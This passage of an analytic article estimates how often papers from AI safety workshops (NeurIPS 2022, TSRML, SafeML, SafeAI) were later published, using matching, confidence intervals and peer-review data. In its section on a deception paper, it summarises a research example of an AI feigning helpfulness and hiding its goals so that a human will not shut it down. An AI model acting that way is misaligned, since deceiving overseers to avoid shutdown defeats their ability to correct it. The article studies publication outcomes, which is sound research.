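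All ten firm matches appeared at 2023 venues, within about a year of the workshop. This is weak evidence that safety papers get published quickly, because a search that starts with the papers most likely to have been published tends to find the quick successes first. A paper published after three years and two rejections could easily be among the 17.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

Six papers (20 per cent of the sample) reached the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and another six (20 per cent) reached a different conference or a journal, counting doubtful matches. Without those matches, each group has five papers, or 17 per cent. One paper (3 per cent) is on arXiv only. So far, no paper has been found to appear only in archival workshop proceedings or to be absent everywhere. The remaining 57 per cent have no outcome yet.

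The shares under outcomes 1 and 2 can only rise, unless a firm match proves wrong. How far they rise depends on the other 17 papers. If a quarter of those (about four) have an archival version, the total is 16 of 30, or 53 per cent. If half do, it is about 70 per cent. Three would bring the total to exactly half, or five if neither doubtful match counts. The 17 probably have a lower publication rate than the 13, since the search began with the more promising papers. Even so, half or more of the 30 papers seem likely to have an archival version, since that requires only three to five of the 17.

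Nothing in the abstracts suggests that the 17 papers are unpublishable. The poster on adversarial patches reports that two printed patterns placed away from an object cut a detector's average confidence that the object was there to 13 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for an earlier single-patch attack. Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that it targeted sexual content but not violence or gore. Either paper could have been published later at a conference, but confirming that would require a search.

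Finishing the trace would still leave a margin of error for anyone who wants to generalise from 30 posters to the workshop as a whole. The usual way to express it for a small sample is a 95 per cent Wilson interval. If p is the share in the sample, n is the number of papers and z is 1.96, the interval runs between the two values of

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

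Intervals calculated this way contain the true share for roughly 95 in every 100 random samples. If 15 out of 30 sampled papers had been published later, the interval would run from 33 to 67 per cent, so the true share for the workshop could be a third or two thirds. Doubling the sample would narrow the interval only to 38 to 62 per cent if the result were 30 out of 60. The formula assumes that the sample comes from a very large group, but 30 posters are almost a quarter of the 133. Allowing for this narrows the first interval slightly, to about 35 to 65 per cent.

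A simpler textbook formula omits the z² terms and is unreliable for proportions near 0 or 100 per cent. If 29 of the 30 papers had archival versions, it would give an upper limit of 103 per cent, while Wilson's formula would give a range of 83 to 99 per cent.

Ten of the 30 posters are so far known to have been published later, for which the formula gives an interval of 19 to 51 per cent. Only the lower end is usable, because further finds would only raise it, while the upper end assumes that the other 20 papers were not published, and nobody has looked for 17 of them. If the 30 posters were a random sample, we could be fairly confident that at least 19 per cent of the workshop's papers were later published, or 25 per cent if both doubtful matches count.

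The first 30 papers aren't a random sample, though. The order on the workshop's page is unexplained, and papers by the same people appear close together. Marius Hobbhahn is the first author of posters 3 and 4, and Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate wrote both 8 and 11. If the order follows submission time, for instance, the first 30 might over-represent organised authors with finished papers. The clustering also makes the sample somewhat less informative than 30 unrelated papers would be. Drawing 30 of the 133 at random would fix this with little effort. Tracing all 133 would remove the sampling error for this workshop and leave only mistakes in matching.

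### Robustness and alignment papers

An obvious question is whether papers on robustness and uncertainty get published more often than papers on alignment. The trace can't answer it yet.

The workshop's page doesn't sort the posters by theme, so the grouping below is a judgement based on titles and, where available, abstracts. The alignment group includes papers on learning what people want, on side effects and on deception. Some placements are debatable. For example, "Bandits with Costly Reward Observations" is in the alignment group because it deals with paying for human feedback, but it could also be classed as ordinary learning theory.

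| Subject | Posters | Searched | Archival version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and uncertainty | 17 | 6 | 5, plus 1 doubtful |
| Alignment | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Other | 6 | 2 | 1, plus 1 doubtful |

The publication rates for alignment papers and for robustness and uncertainty papers can't yet be compared fairly, because the search has covered most of the first group but only about a third of the second. In the table, four of seven alignment papers (57 per cent) and five of 17 robustness and uncertainty papers (29 per cent) are listed as published. If every unsearched paper in the second group had been published, that group would be far ahead.

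There is weak evidence that venue varied by topic. Four of the five firm matches on robustness and uncertainty reached the main track of ICLR or NeurIPS, compared with one of the four on alignment. The other three alignment papers went to AAAI and UAI. All three are mathematical, and two are by the same pair of authors, so the difference may have more to do with where theorists prefer to publish than with how reviewers treat alignment.

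Even once the tracing is finished, there would be too few alignment papers for a useful comparison. With four of seven papers published, the Wilson interval for the publication rate is 25 to 84 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 40 and 60 per cent would require about 97 papers in each group. The whole workshop had 133, so such a comparison has to combine several workshops.

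## Do other safety workshops show the same pattern?

All six papers presented as contributed talks at TSRML, the trustworthy machine learning workshop at NeurIPS 2022, later appeared at an archival conference or in a journal. At least ten of the 30 posters from the safety workshop at the same conference did too. But organisers tend to give talks to the papers they rate most highly, so talks would be expected to have a higher publication rate than posters. Papers from two other workshops, SafeML in 2019 and SafeAI in 2022, have not yet been traced, nor have any from 2024 or 2025, so it is not yet known whether the pattern holds in other years and at other conferences.

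### Six talks at TSRML

TSRML is a close match for the safety workshop. Both met online on 9 December 2022, so papers from both have had almost three years and ten months to appear elsewhere. TSRML (2022) aimed to connect researchers in security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning. TSRML's *Schedule* (2022) lists six contributed talks of 10 or 15 minutes each, eight invited talks, two poster sessions and a panel.

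The first talk was about graph neural networks, which classify the items in a graph partly by their connections. An attacker can fool these models by adding or removing connections. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out that most items have few connections, so a few changes may alter the right answer. They built artificial graphs for which they could calculate the right answer, and found that every model they tested sometimes kept its old answer after the right one had changed.

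Gosch and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ICLR 2023 under the same title. They must have submitted it the previous autumn, but it didn't appear on arXiv until May 2023, so here too the arXiv date doesn't reliably show which version came first.

*DensePure* also appeared at ICLR 2023, with one word of its subtitle changed. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to clean inputs that may have been tampered with, and then passes them to a classifier. TSRML's deadline was 5 October 2022. If ICLR's deadline was in late September that year, as it is now, both papers were already under review there when their authors submitted them to the workshop.

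*Controllable Attack and Improved Adversarial Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper by Liu, Chakraborty and Huang, appeared at ICLR 2024 as *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). In both versions, the attacker can't tamper with a program's inputs and instead controls another agent in the same environment. Both abstracts also describe the problem that such an agent tends to behave oddly enough for people to notice.

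The ICLR version adds a fourth author and limits how often the attacker is in control, which is presumably what "controllable" meant. Liu and colleagues kept "improved adversarial training" as a section heading. This is a firm match. ICLR's 2024 deadline fell in autumn 2023, so they submitted this version after the workshop.

The talk on private fine-tuning took the longest to appear as a published paper. The method adapts a large model to sensitive data by changing only about 0.1 per cent of its parameters, while limiting what the model can reveal about any one person. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) posted the paper on arXiv on 30 September 2022. The archival version, *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* (2024), appeared in the ICML 2024 proceedings almost two years later. Given the posting date, the paper may have been submitted to ICLR 2023 and rejected.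 This is a guess, but it is easy to check because ICLR keeps rejected papers public.

The other two papers went to venues outside the three main conferences. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that answers questions about a model's predictions in ordinary conversation. In the evaluation, 73 per cent of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it instead of existing systems to understand a disease prediction model. Slack and colleagues date the journal version, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, to 27 July 2023. The preprint dates from July 2022, so they might have submitted the paper to the journal before or after the workshop.

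*zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without handing over their data. The method is meant to catch users who sabotage the model, without exposing anyone's contribution. The paper appeared at ICCV, a computer vision conference that normally takes submissions in March for its autumn meeting, so it was probably submitted after the workshop.

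Four of the six papers therefore reached the main track of ICLR or ICML (outcome 1), and two reached another conference or a journal (outcome 2). Authors submitted two of the six to the archival venue before the workshop and three afterwards, and the order is unclear for one. The safety workshop's posters had a similar mix, with five submitted before, four after and one unclear.

The talks also show that an early count can miss papers, since only four of the six had appeared a year after the workshop. All ten firm matches among the safety workshop's posters date from 2023. If the posters followed the same two-to-one ratio of quick to slow papers, about five more would have appeared later. Talks may well be published faster than posters, so this is only a rough estimate of how many late papers remain to be found.

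### SafeML, 2019

ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop (SafeML) met in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. It had no proceedings, and the organisers allowed papers that were under review at a conference or journal. They also accepted extensions of work that had already appeared elsewhere. Anyone tracing these papers therefore has to check that an archival version came after the workshop and contains what was new there.

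Krakovna reports that the workshop accepted 35 papers, five of them on long-term safety. The other 30 consisted of 14 on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), five on interpretability, three on safe reinforcement learning, three on other kinds of robustness, two on fairness, two on verification and one on privacy. As in 2022, a single publication rate for the whole workshop would mostly describe near-term research.

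The five long-term papers differ a lot from one another, which affects where a later version might be:

- David Krueger and three colleagues showed that a learning program can have an incentive to change the tasks it gets instead of doing them better. In Krakovna's example, a household robot has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and wakes the owner early because that makes the prediction easier.
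- Ryan Carey modified three standard test environments so that the reward an agent observed differed from the true one. He tested quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the one that scores highest. They earned more true reward than either an ordinary reinforcement learning agent or one that imitated demonstrations.
- Vanessa Kosoy devised an algorithm that avoids irrecoverable mistakes by delegating some actions to an adviser. The cost of learning, compared with acting optimally from the start, grows more slowly than the time spent.
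- Zac Kenton and three colleagues trained agents in a few simple grid worlds and tested them in new ones. Combining several models helped the agents avoid catastrophes, and so did training a separate classifier to block dangerous actions.
- Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that governments require AI developers to buy regulatory services from private companies, which the government would oversee.

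The first four could plausibly have gone to a machine learning conference, but the fifth fits best in a law or policy journal. A search that covered only machine learning venues could wrongly classify it as workshop-only. Author order can also mislead a search, since Krakovna puts Clark first while SafeML's list of accepted papers puts Hadfield first. Carey and Kosoy are easier to trace because each wrote alone. Only one of the other 30 papers has a single author.

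Even tracing all five of these would leave a very wide margin of error. The 95 per cent Wilson interval would run from 0 to 43 per cent if none had an archival version, and from 57 to 100 per cent if all five did. Any result in between would be close to uninformative. With two of five, for example, the interval would be 12 to 77 per cent.

SafeML also had three contributed talks, which would make a fairer comparison with TSRML's six. One was Krueger's. Avraham Ruderman presented a way to find surprising failures in trained agents, such as not reaching the goal in a simple maze. Beomsu Kim explained why training against adversarial examples makes a neural network's gradients easier to interpret. These gradients measure how sensitive the network's output is to each part of the input.

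### SafeAI and its proceedings

SafeAI is a workshop series at the AAAI conference. In its 2019 call for papers, it invited position papers of two to four pages, technical papers of six to eight pages and talk proposals. Two or three reviewers assessed each paper and could see the authors' names unless the authors chose to stay anonymous, whereas SafeML and TSRML hid authors' names from reviewers. The organisers did not mention proceedings or republication in the call, so authors couldn't tell from it whether taking part would limit where they could publish later.

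In the opening slides, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022), SafeAI's organisers directed participants to the proceedings, volume 3087 of CEUR-WS. Authors who opted out of the volume could still submit the same paper to ICML or ICLR, but those who stayed in might not have been allowed to.

Because authors can opt out of SafeAI's proceedings, a researcher could compare the workshop's programme with the volume to identify the papers withheld, then check how many papers in each group were published later. A much higher rate among the withheld papers would suggest that authors choose proceedings when they don't expect to publish elsewhere, but not that inclusion in the proceedings prevented later publication.

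The subject matter may also lower SafeAI's rate. The organisers wanted technical, ethical and legal perspectives, and warned participants that "it's probably possible to harshly criticise any paper here today" because everyone would have missed something. A paper that mixes engineering with law may suit a workshop like this better than any main conference track. SafeAI's short position papers also have few archival venues.

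"Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?", by Peter He, Borja Leon and Francesco Belardinelli, won SafeAI's Best Paper Award in 2022. It concerns shielding, which blocks a learning agent's action when a separate check predicts that the action is unsafe. The programme committee shortlisted the papers with the best review scores, and the workshop chairs voted during the meeting. Unless its authors opted out of the volume, the paper belongs under outcome 3 (archival workshop proceedings) until a search finds a later version. Belardinelli also co-wrote the deception paper that NeurIPS published in its main track in 2023.

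The table lists the papers from all three workshops. The times run to 7 October 2026.

| Workshop paper | Workshop | Later venue | Submitted there before the workshop? | Time since the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift | SafeML 2019 | not traced | – | 7 years 5 months |
| How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming? | SafeML 2019 | not traced | – | 7 years 5 months |
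| Delegative Reinforcement Learning | SafeML 2019 | not traced | – | 7 years 5 months |
| Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning | SafeML 2019 | not traced | – | 7 years 5 months |
| Regulatory Markets for AI Safety | SafeML 2019 | not traced | – | 7 years 5 months |
| Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences? (best paper) | SafeAI 2022 | not traced | – | 4 years 7 months |
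| Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning (talk) | TSRML 2022 | ICLR 2023 | yes | 3 years 10 months |
| Controllable Attack and Improved Adversarial Training (talk) | TSRML 2022 | ICLR 2024 | no | 3 years 10 months |
| DensePure (talk) | TSRML 2022 | ICLR 2023 | yes | 3 years 10 months |
| Differentially Private Bias-Term only Fine-tuning (talk) | TSRML 2022 | ICML 2024 | no | 3 years 10 months |
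| TalkToModel (talk) | TSRML 2022 | *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023 | unclear | 3 years 10 months |
| zPROBE (talk) | TSRML 2022 | ICCV 2023 | probably not | 3 years 10 months |

### Why talks do better than posters

We can infer little about the rest of TSRML's papers from the six-out-of-six result. If half of a workshop's papers eventually reached an archival venue, and organisers were three times as likely to choose one of those for a talk as one of the others, then three quarters of the papers chosen for talks would reach an archival venue.

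If each of the six talks had a three-quarters chance of later being published, independently of the others, all six would be published about 18 per cent of the time. If the organisers had picked the six at random from a workshop where half the papers were later published, this would happen about 1.6 per cent of the time. So either more than half of TSRML's papers were later published, or the organisers picked papers that were more likely to be published, or both. Tracing a random sample of TSRML's posters would distinguish these explanations.

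A best paper award involves even stronger selection. At SafeAI, a paper had to be among the best-scored and then win a vote, so whether the winner was later published would be a poor guide to whether the other papers were.

The six talks also barely cover alignment. Their subjects are attacks, privacy, explanation and sabotage by users, which people outside AI safety also publish on. The talks support the idea that good safety workshop papers on robustness and privacy are later published at main conferences or in journals, but they aren't evidence about papers on hidden incentives or deceptive agents. SafeML's five long-term papers are more relevant to that question, despite their small number.

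### Workshops in 2024 and 2025

A low count for a recent workshop may only mean that its papers are still under review. Papers from December 2025 workshops have had ten months to be published, and those from December 2024 have had 22. As a rough guide, four of the six papers presented as talks at TSRML had been published ten months after the workshop, one of them only days earlier, and all six had been published after 22 months.

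Newer workshop papers have had fewer chances to be accepted at a main conference. A paper from a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025 could have been submitted to ICML in January and, after a rejection, to NeurIPS in May. If NeurIPS also rejected it, it may now be under review at ICLR, which won't announce its decisions until December. A paper from a December 2024 workshop could have received five decisions from these three conferences by now.

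If each attempt had a 25 per cent chance of success, which is in the middle of the conferences' usual acceptance rates, the share accepted after n attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.25)^n$$

This gives 44 per cent after two attempts and 76 per cent after five. Two workshops with equally good papers could therefore differ by 32 percentage points just because one took place a year earlier. The real gap is probably smaller because authors don't resubmit at every opportunity. A paper that two conferences have rejected is also likely to be weaker than average, so later attempts add less than calculated.

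A fair comparison would count how many of each workshop's papers were published within the same amount of time after the workshop. For a December 2025 workshop, that means comparing its count in October 2026 with the number of TSRML papers published by October 2023, and treating papers still under review as undecided.

### How selective the workshops were

Differences in acceptance rates could also produce differences in later publication. A workshop that rejects most submissions screens out many papers that a main track would turn down, while one that accepts nearly everything leaves those papers in the count. No acceptance rate was found for SafeML, SafeAI, TSRML or the 2022 safety workshop.

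Workshop proposals give only part of the answer. NeurIPS (2022) asked organisers to estimate how many submissions they would get, especially if the workshop had run before. The aim was to have three reviews per paper and at most three papers per reviewer, so organisers needed at least one reviewer for every submission. The number of reviewers in a proposal therefore roughly indicates how many papers its organisers expected. But organisers write proposals before the call for papers goes out, so a proposal can't include that year's acceptance rate. Proposals for later editions of a recurring workshop are more promising, because their organisers may report what happened last time. ICLR's proposals are the easiest to check because ICLR posts them on OpenReview.

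Krakovna writes in her report on SafeML that half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, as were 14 of the 30 near-term papers accepted. If exactly half of the submissions were, papers on adversarial examples were about seven eighths as likely to be accepted as other near-term papers (14 acceptances against 16, from equal numbers of submissions). If the true share was 45 per cent, they were slightly more likely to be accepted. Either way, SafeML's many papers on adversarial examples reflect what people submitted more than what reviewers preferred. Krakovna gives no such figure for the long-term papers, so we can't tell whether only five were accepted because few were submitted or because reviewers rejected many.

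## Did the workshop help, or would the papers have been published anyway?

Nobody seems to have measured whether safety workshops help papers get published. About half of the firm matches from the 2022 safety workshop were probably already under review at a conference, so the workshop can't have helped them much. Whether it helped the others depends on how many of them would have been published anyway.

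### Why a high share proves little

A workshop can look helpful without improving any papers if its organisers are good at picking strong ones. Suppose authors submit 100 papers to a workshop that has no effect on later publication. Fifty are strong, with an 80 per cent chance of later publication, and fifty are weak, with a 20 per cent chance. The organisers accept 40 strong papers and ten weak ones. On average, 68 per cent of the accepted papers will later be published, compared with 32 per cent of the rejected ones.

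Let W be the share of a workshop's papers that are later published, and C the share in some comparison group. Let W₀ be the share of the workshop's own papers that would have been published if the workshop had never taken place. Then

$$W-C=(W-W_0)+(W_0-C)$$

The first bracket is the workshop's effect, and the second is the difference due to selection. We can count W and C but not W₀, because we can't observe how the workshop papers would have done without the workshop. A comparison group is useful only if its papers do about as well as the workshop papers would have done without the workshop, so that the second bracket is close to zero.

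### Computer science preprints as a baseline

One possible comparison is with computer science papers in general. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traced 141,961 computer science papers first posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017, and found that 65.7 per cent were published under an unchanged title. For 28.7 per cent, arXiv itself listed a DOI or a publication venue. Lin and colleagues found the other 37.0 per cent by searching two databases, Crossref and DBLP, for publications with the same title and the preprint's first author.

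For the remaining preprints, they trained a language model to judge whether two titles belonged to the same work, and accepted a match only if the preprint's first author was also an author of the publication. This matched another 11.4 per cent of the preprints, for a total of 77.1 per cent.

The 11.4 per cent figure for papers published under a new title is less reliable than the rest. The method classified 78 per cent of test pairs correctly, but the false pairs never had an author in common, so the test couldn't show how often the method mistakes a follow-up by the same first author for a new version of the old paper. If half of the test pairs were true matches, the published scores fit a method that made no false matches in the test and missed about 44 per cent of the true ones. The real share could therefore be higher or lower.

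The total of 77.1 per cent is a poor comparison for safety workshops. It includes papers that authors posted on arXiv after publication, which were all published by definition. It also includes book chapters, reports and possibly some workshop papers, since dblp's *5th International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR 2017* lists that conference's workshop papers as proceedings. The subjects also differ, and the largest category, information theory, had more than twice as many preprints as machine learning.

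Workshop papers also seem to be less finished than the average preprint. Four of the ten firm matches from the 2022 workshop had new titles, while Lin and colleagues found new titles for about one in seven published preprints. The difference may be partly due to matches that their method missed, and ten papers is a very small sample, but it is consistent with people bringing early work to workshops.

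Lin and colleagues conclude that posting a paper on a preprint server contributes to its acceptance, but they have no comparison group of papers that were never posted, so the posted papers might have been accepted anyway. They also recommend sharing source code because 79.7 per cent of preprints with code were published. That is less than three percentage points above the figure for all preprints, and researchers with solid results may be more willing to share their code. Published preprints had a median of ten citations and unpublished ones a median of one, which could be because the published papers were better, because more people saw them, or both.

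### What happened to papers that NeurIPS rejected

Rejected conference papers are a tougher comparison group, because reviewers have already found fault with them. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed up the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014, whose programme they had chaired. They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, for all 1,264 rejected papers and found 680, counting a match when the title was similar and the submission's contact author was listed as an author.

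| Where the rejected paper was found | Papers | Share of 1,264 |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 72 | 5.7% |
| AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics | 57 | 4.5% |
| ICML | 33 | 2.6% |
| CVPR | 17 | 1.3% |
| A later NeurIPS | 15 | 1.2% |
| *Journal of Machine Learning Research* | 14 | 1.1% |
| IJCAI, a general AI conference | 14 | 1.1% |
| ICLR | 13 | 1.0% |
| UAI | 11 | 0.9% |
| Other venues, with fewer than ten papers each | 181 | 14.3% |
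| arXiv only | 177 | 14.0% |
| Online, without a venue | 76 | 6.0% |
| Not found | 584 | 46.2% |

At least 427 of the rejected papers (34 per cent) appeared at another venue. If every paper the search missed had also been published, the share would be 80 per cent. Only 61 papers (5 per cent) are known to have reached ICML, ICLR or a later NeurIPS. Deadlines are probably part of the reason. AAAI's deadline was six days after NeurIPS announced its decisions, and AISTATS's was a month after, so authors could resubmit to either almost immediately.

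The minimum for the 2022 safety workshop is nearly the same, at ten of 30 papers. But we don't know what happened to a large share of the papers in both groups, so we can't tell from the similarity whether the workshop helped.

These papers are not a good match for safety workshop papers either. They were full-length papers on machine learning in general, and all had just been rejected. Safety workshop papers range from early results to papers that a conference is about to accept. The NeurIPS figures are a reasonable guide for the workshop papers that were recently rejected, but nobody knows how many of those there are.

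### How far a second attempt can get a paper

Some papers get published after a workshop simply because their authors try again. An experiment that Cortes and Lawrence ran at NeurIPS 2014 indicates roughly how often this might happen. They sent about 10 per cent of submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees, and 166 papers went through both reviews.

| | First committee accepted | First committee rejected |
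|---|---|---|
| Second committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Second committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. The second committee accepted 22 (18 per cent) of the 123 papers that the first rejected, and the first accepted 17 per cent of those that the second rejected. A rejected paper would therefore have had a more than one in six chance of being accepted by a new set of reviewers, without any changes to the text. If its authors had presented it at a workshop between the two attempts, they might well have credited the workshop for the acceptance.

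Cortes and Lawrence attribute much of this inconsistency to differences of opinion. They split each score into parts reflecting the paper itself, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's individual view of that paper. After removing general generosity, they estimated that about half of the remaining variation in scores came from reviewers' individual views.

Cortes and Lawrence also tested whether scores predicted citations, which they measured on a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. The correlation between average score and citations was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they found. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at identifying strong ones. Some of the difference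 between the two correlations may arise because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation.

Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was a better predictor for accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers. If they are right, a workshop could make a real difference by helping authors write more clearly, because a few conversations at a poster will quickly show them which parts people don't understand.

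### ICLR 2017 and its workshop track

A better comparison group would be papers that went through the same review as the workshop papers and got similar scores. ICLR 2017 comes close to providing one. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2017 Venue Overview*, ICLR accepted 198 of 490 submissions for the main track, placed 47 in a workshop track, and rejected 245.

According to ICLR's call for papers, *Conference Track*, authors had to submit by 4 November 2016, and the organisers planned to invite to the workshop track some of the rejected papers that "distinguish themselves for their originality". A separate call, ICLR's *Workshop Track*, invited three-page abstracts on very new ideas, late results and positions. These abstracts went through a light review, and authors could publish them elsewhere.

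A comparison using ICLR 2017 therefore has to start from the decisions on conference submissions, not from the list of posters. ICLR's *Workshop Poster Sessions* lists 111 posters, so at least 64 must have come from the separate call. At least nine titles are about attacks that fool a model or defences against them, which would fit a safety workshop. Most of the rest are about ordinary machine learning, from chemistry to music generation.

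The scores of accepted and rejected papers overlap, which makes a comparison possible. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2017 statistics*, average scores ranged from 5.0 to 9.6 for accepted papers, with a mean of 6.9, and from 2.0 to 6.5 for rejected papers, with a mean of 4.7. The mean for all submissions was 5.65. These figures imply a mean of about 5.3 for the 47 workshop papers, so reviewers mostly rated them lower than the accepted papers but somewhat higher than the typical rejected paper.

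A researcher could match each workshop paper with rejected papers on similar subjects that had nearly the same average score, then check which were later published in an archival venue. If 60 per cent of the workshop papers and 45 per cent of the matched rejects were, acceptance to the workshop might have raised the publication rate by up to 15 percentage points. Because the scores were so close, reviewers' opinions of the papers would not be an obvious explanation for the gap.

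But papers with equal scores can still differ in quality. ICLR's organisers said they would choose papers for originality, and an unusual idea may do better at the next conference than a competent but familiar one, or worse if the next reviewers also find it unconvincing. Either way, the difference would look like an effect of the workshop.

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki ran into the same problem with ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 in *Bias at the Borderline* (2026). They estimated the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance and kept only the papers within half a standard deviation of it. Within this band, the chance of acceptance still rose from about 12 per cent at the bottom to 86 per cent at the top. An area chair who has read a paper may also know things about it that its average score doesn't capture.

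Area chairs may also be influenced by who wrote a paper. Among borderline papers with the same scores, the acceptance rate was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower for those without an author from a top-25 institution. The gap was 3.4 points when an arXiv version had revealed the authors before the decision, and 0.2 points otherwise. If ICLR had held papers without a top-25 author to a higher standard, they should have done better afterwards than others with the same scores. Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence of this in 27 tests, though they stress that the result doesn't prove the decisions were fair.

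Reputation could have had more influence in 2017, because ICLR submissions weren't anonymous that year. If chairs were more likely to invite well-known researchers to the workshop track, and those researchers also find it easier to publish elsewhere, the workshop papers would be published later more often even if the poster sessions didn't improve them.

With only 47 workshop papers, 94 matched rejects and publication rates near 50 per cent, such a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 25 percentage points. It would probably miss an effect of 5 or 10 points, which seems more plausible for a single poster session.

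### What the ICLR citation data show

We found no published citation comparison that treats the 47 workshop papers as a separate group. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021) compiled the most relevant dataset for *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*. It contains reviews and decisions for ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2020, and citation counts for 2017 to 2019. They reported that 50.1 per cent of the 489 submissions in 2017 were accepted, which is 245 papers. That equals the 198 accepted papers plus the 47 in the workshop track, so they almost certainly counted workshop invitations as acceptances. Any average for their accepted papers in 2017 would mix the two groups we want to compare.

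The data suggest that most rejected papers could be traced. Wang and colleagues obtained citation counts for 210 rejected papers from 2017, about 86 per cent of the 244 they treated as rejected. They describe these papers as published elsewhere, but they also mention that rejected papers gather citations on arXiv, so the 86 per cent probably isn't a rate of later publication. For more recent years, Ibrahim and colleagues found later records for 70 per cent of rejected papers.

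The missing papers would bias a comparison of citations. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) matched 77.1 per cent of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to records in Semantic Scholar, and the unmatched ones were mostly rejected papers that nobody had reposted to arXiv. These papers probably have few citations, so leaving them out makes the rejected group look more cited than it was, which would make any benefit from the workshop look smaller. Counting them as having no citations could exaggerate the benefit.

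### How one paper on deception developed

Another approach is to look in the papers themselves for signs that the workshop helped. "Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games", a poster from the 2022 safety workshop, is a good candidate because its authors published several versions. A structural causal game is a diagram of what each player knows, decides and wants, with equations that describe how these things affect one another.

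The work began before the NeurIPS workshop. In July 2022, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli presented *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, which gave a different definition, at AISafety, a workshop in Vienna with archival proceedings. A week later, they took a paper with some of the same text to CAUSAL, a workshop in Haifa.

The July definition did not mention what an AI believes or intends. In one example, an AI that may or may not share a human's goals always acts helpfully so that the human won't shut it down. The AI has an incentive to deceive under this definition because its behaviour influences the human only by hiding whether it shares their goals, and the human would shut it down if they knew it didn't. Ward and colleagues acknowledged that the definition was very broad. It even covered an AI that withholds a report without knowing what is in it.

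By the time of the three-page AAMAS version in 2023, the definition had three conditions. The AI must intend to bring about the other player's decision, the other player must believe something false, and the AI must not believe it. A tennis umpire who honestly makes a wrong call therefore doesn't deceive anyone, because the umpire believes the call. Belief and intention are defined through behaviour. For example, a player believes a statement if they act as though they know it is true and would have acted differently if they had known it was false.

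The abstracts of Ward's NeurIPS workshop paper and the AAMAS version differ by only two words, so the new approach was probably in place by December 2022. It may be older, since Ward and colleagues had already noted in the July paper that many philosophers consider deceit intentional, and planned to refine their definition. The main conceptual change thus seems to have come before the NeurIPS workshop, while the experiments with language models came later, in the NeurIPS 2023 paper.

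Nothing in the acknowledgements of the AAMAS version points to the workshop. Ward and colleagues thank ten people and two research groups for "invaluable feedback and assistance", but four of those people and one of the groups already appear in the acknowledgements of the July paper. The AAMAS version cites a paper from January 2023, so Ward and colleagues were still editing it after the workshop and could have added an acknowledgement. The acknowledgements of the NeurIPS 2023 paper have not yet been checked.

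This is weak evidence that the workshop didn't matter. People rarely thank anonymous workshop reviewers, and someone thanked by name might have given their advice at the poster session. The workshop could also have helped in ways the text wouldn't show, such as giving Ward a deadline or introducing him to a future co-author. But the history suggests that colleagues in his research groups were a more important source of feedback, and he would have had those colleagues without the workshop.

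### A study that could settle the question

The best way to form two comparable groups of papers is by lottery. Organisers of safety workshops could review submissions as usual, accept the clearly good papers, reject the clearly unsuitable ones, and draw lots among the rest for the remaining places. On average, the winners and losers would be equally good, original and far along, so any later difference in publication rates would be due to the workshop or to chance.

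Authors would have to state at submission whether a full version was already under review, so the analysis could separate those papers from the ones a workshop could still influence. Three years later, people who didn't know the lottery results would search for archival versions, using a rule written in advance for what counts as the same work. Every paper that won the lottery would count as a workshop paper, even if its authors never attended, because authors who cancel may differ from those who attend.

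The study would need about 390 papers that won the lottery and 390 that lost to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the publication rate from 50 to 60 per cent. If each workshop put 60 papers into the lottery, that would take 13 workshops. Several workshops would have to agree on a common procedure, or one series would have to run the lottery for years.

Even then, the result would apply only to borderline papers. Some of the losers would present at another workshop, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The result would also leave out the value of the reviewers' comments, since winners and losers would both receive them. Organisers could test that separately by randomly choosing which authors get a detailed review and which get a short one.

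NeurIPS 2014 is a precedent for experimenting on real submissions, though workshop organisers may still be reluctant to leave decisions to chance. The chairs told authors that their papers were part of the experiment, and accepted a paper if either of the two committees wanted it. A workshop with room for extra posters could likewise accept more papers as posters and choose only the talks by lottery. This would measure the effect of adding a talk to a poster, but not the effect of the workshop as a whole.

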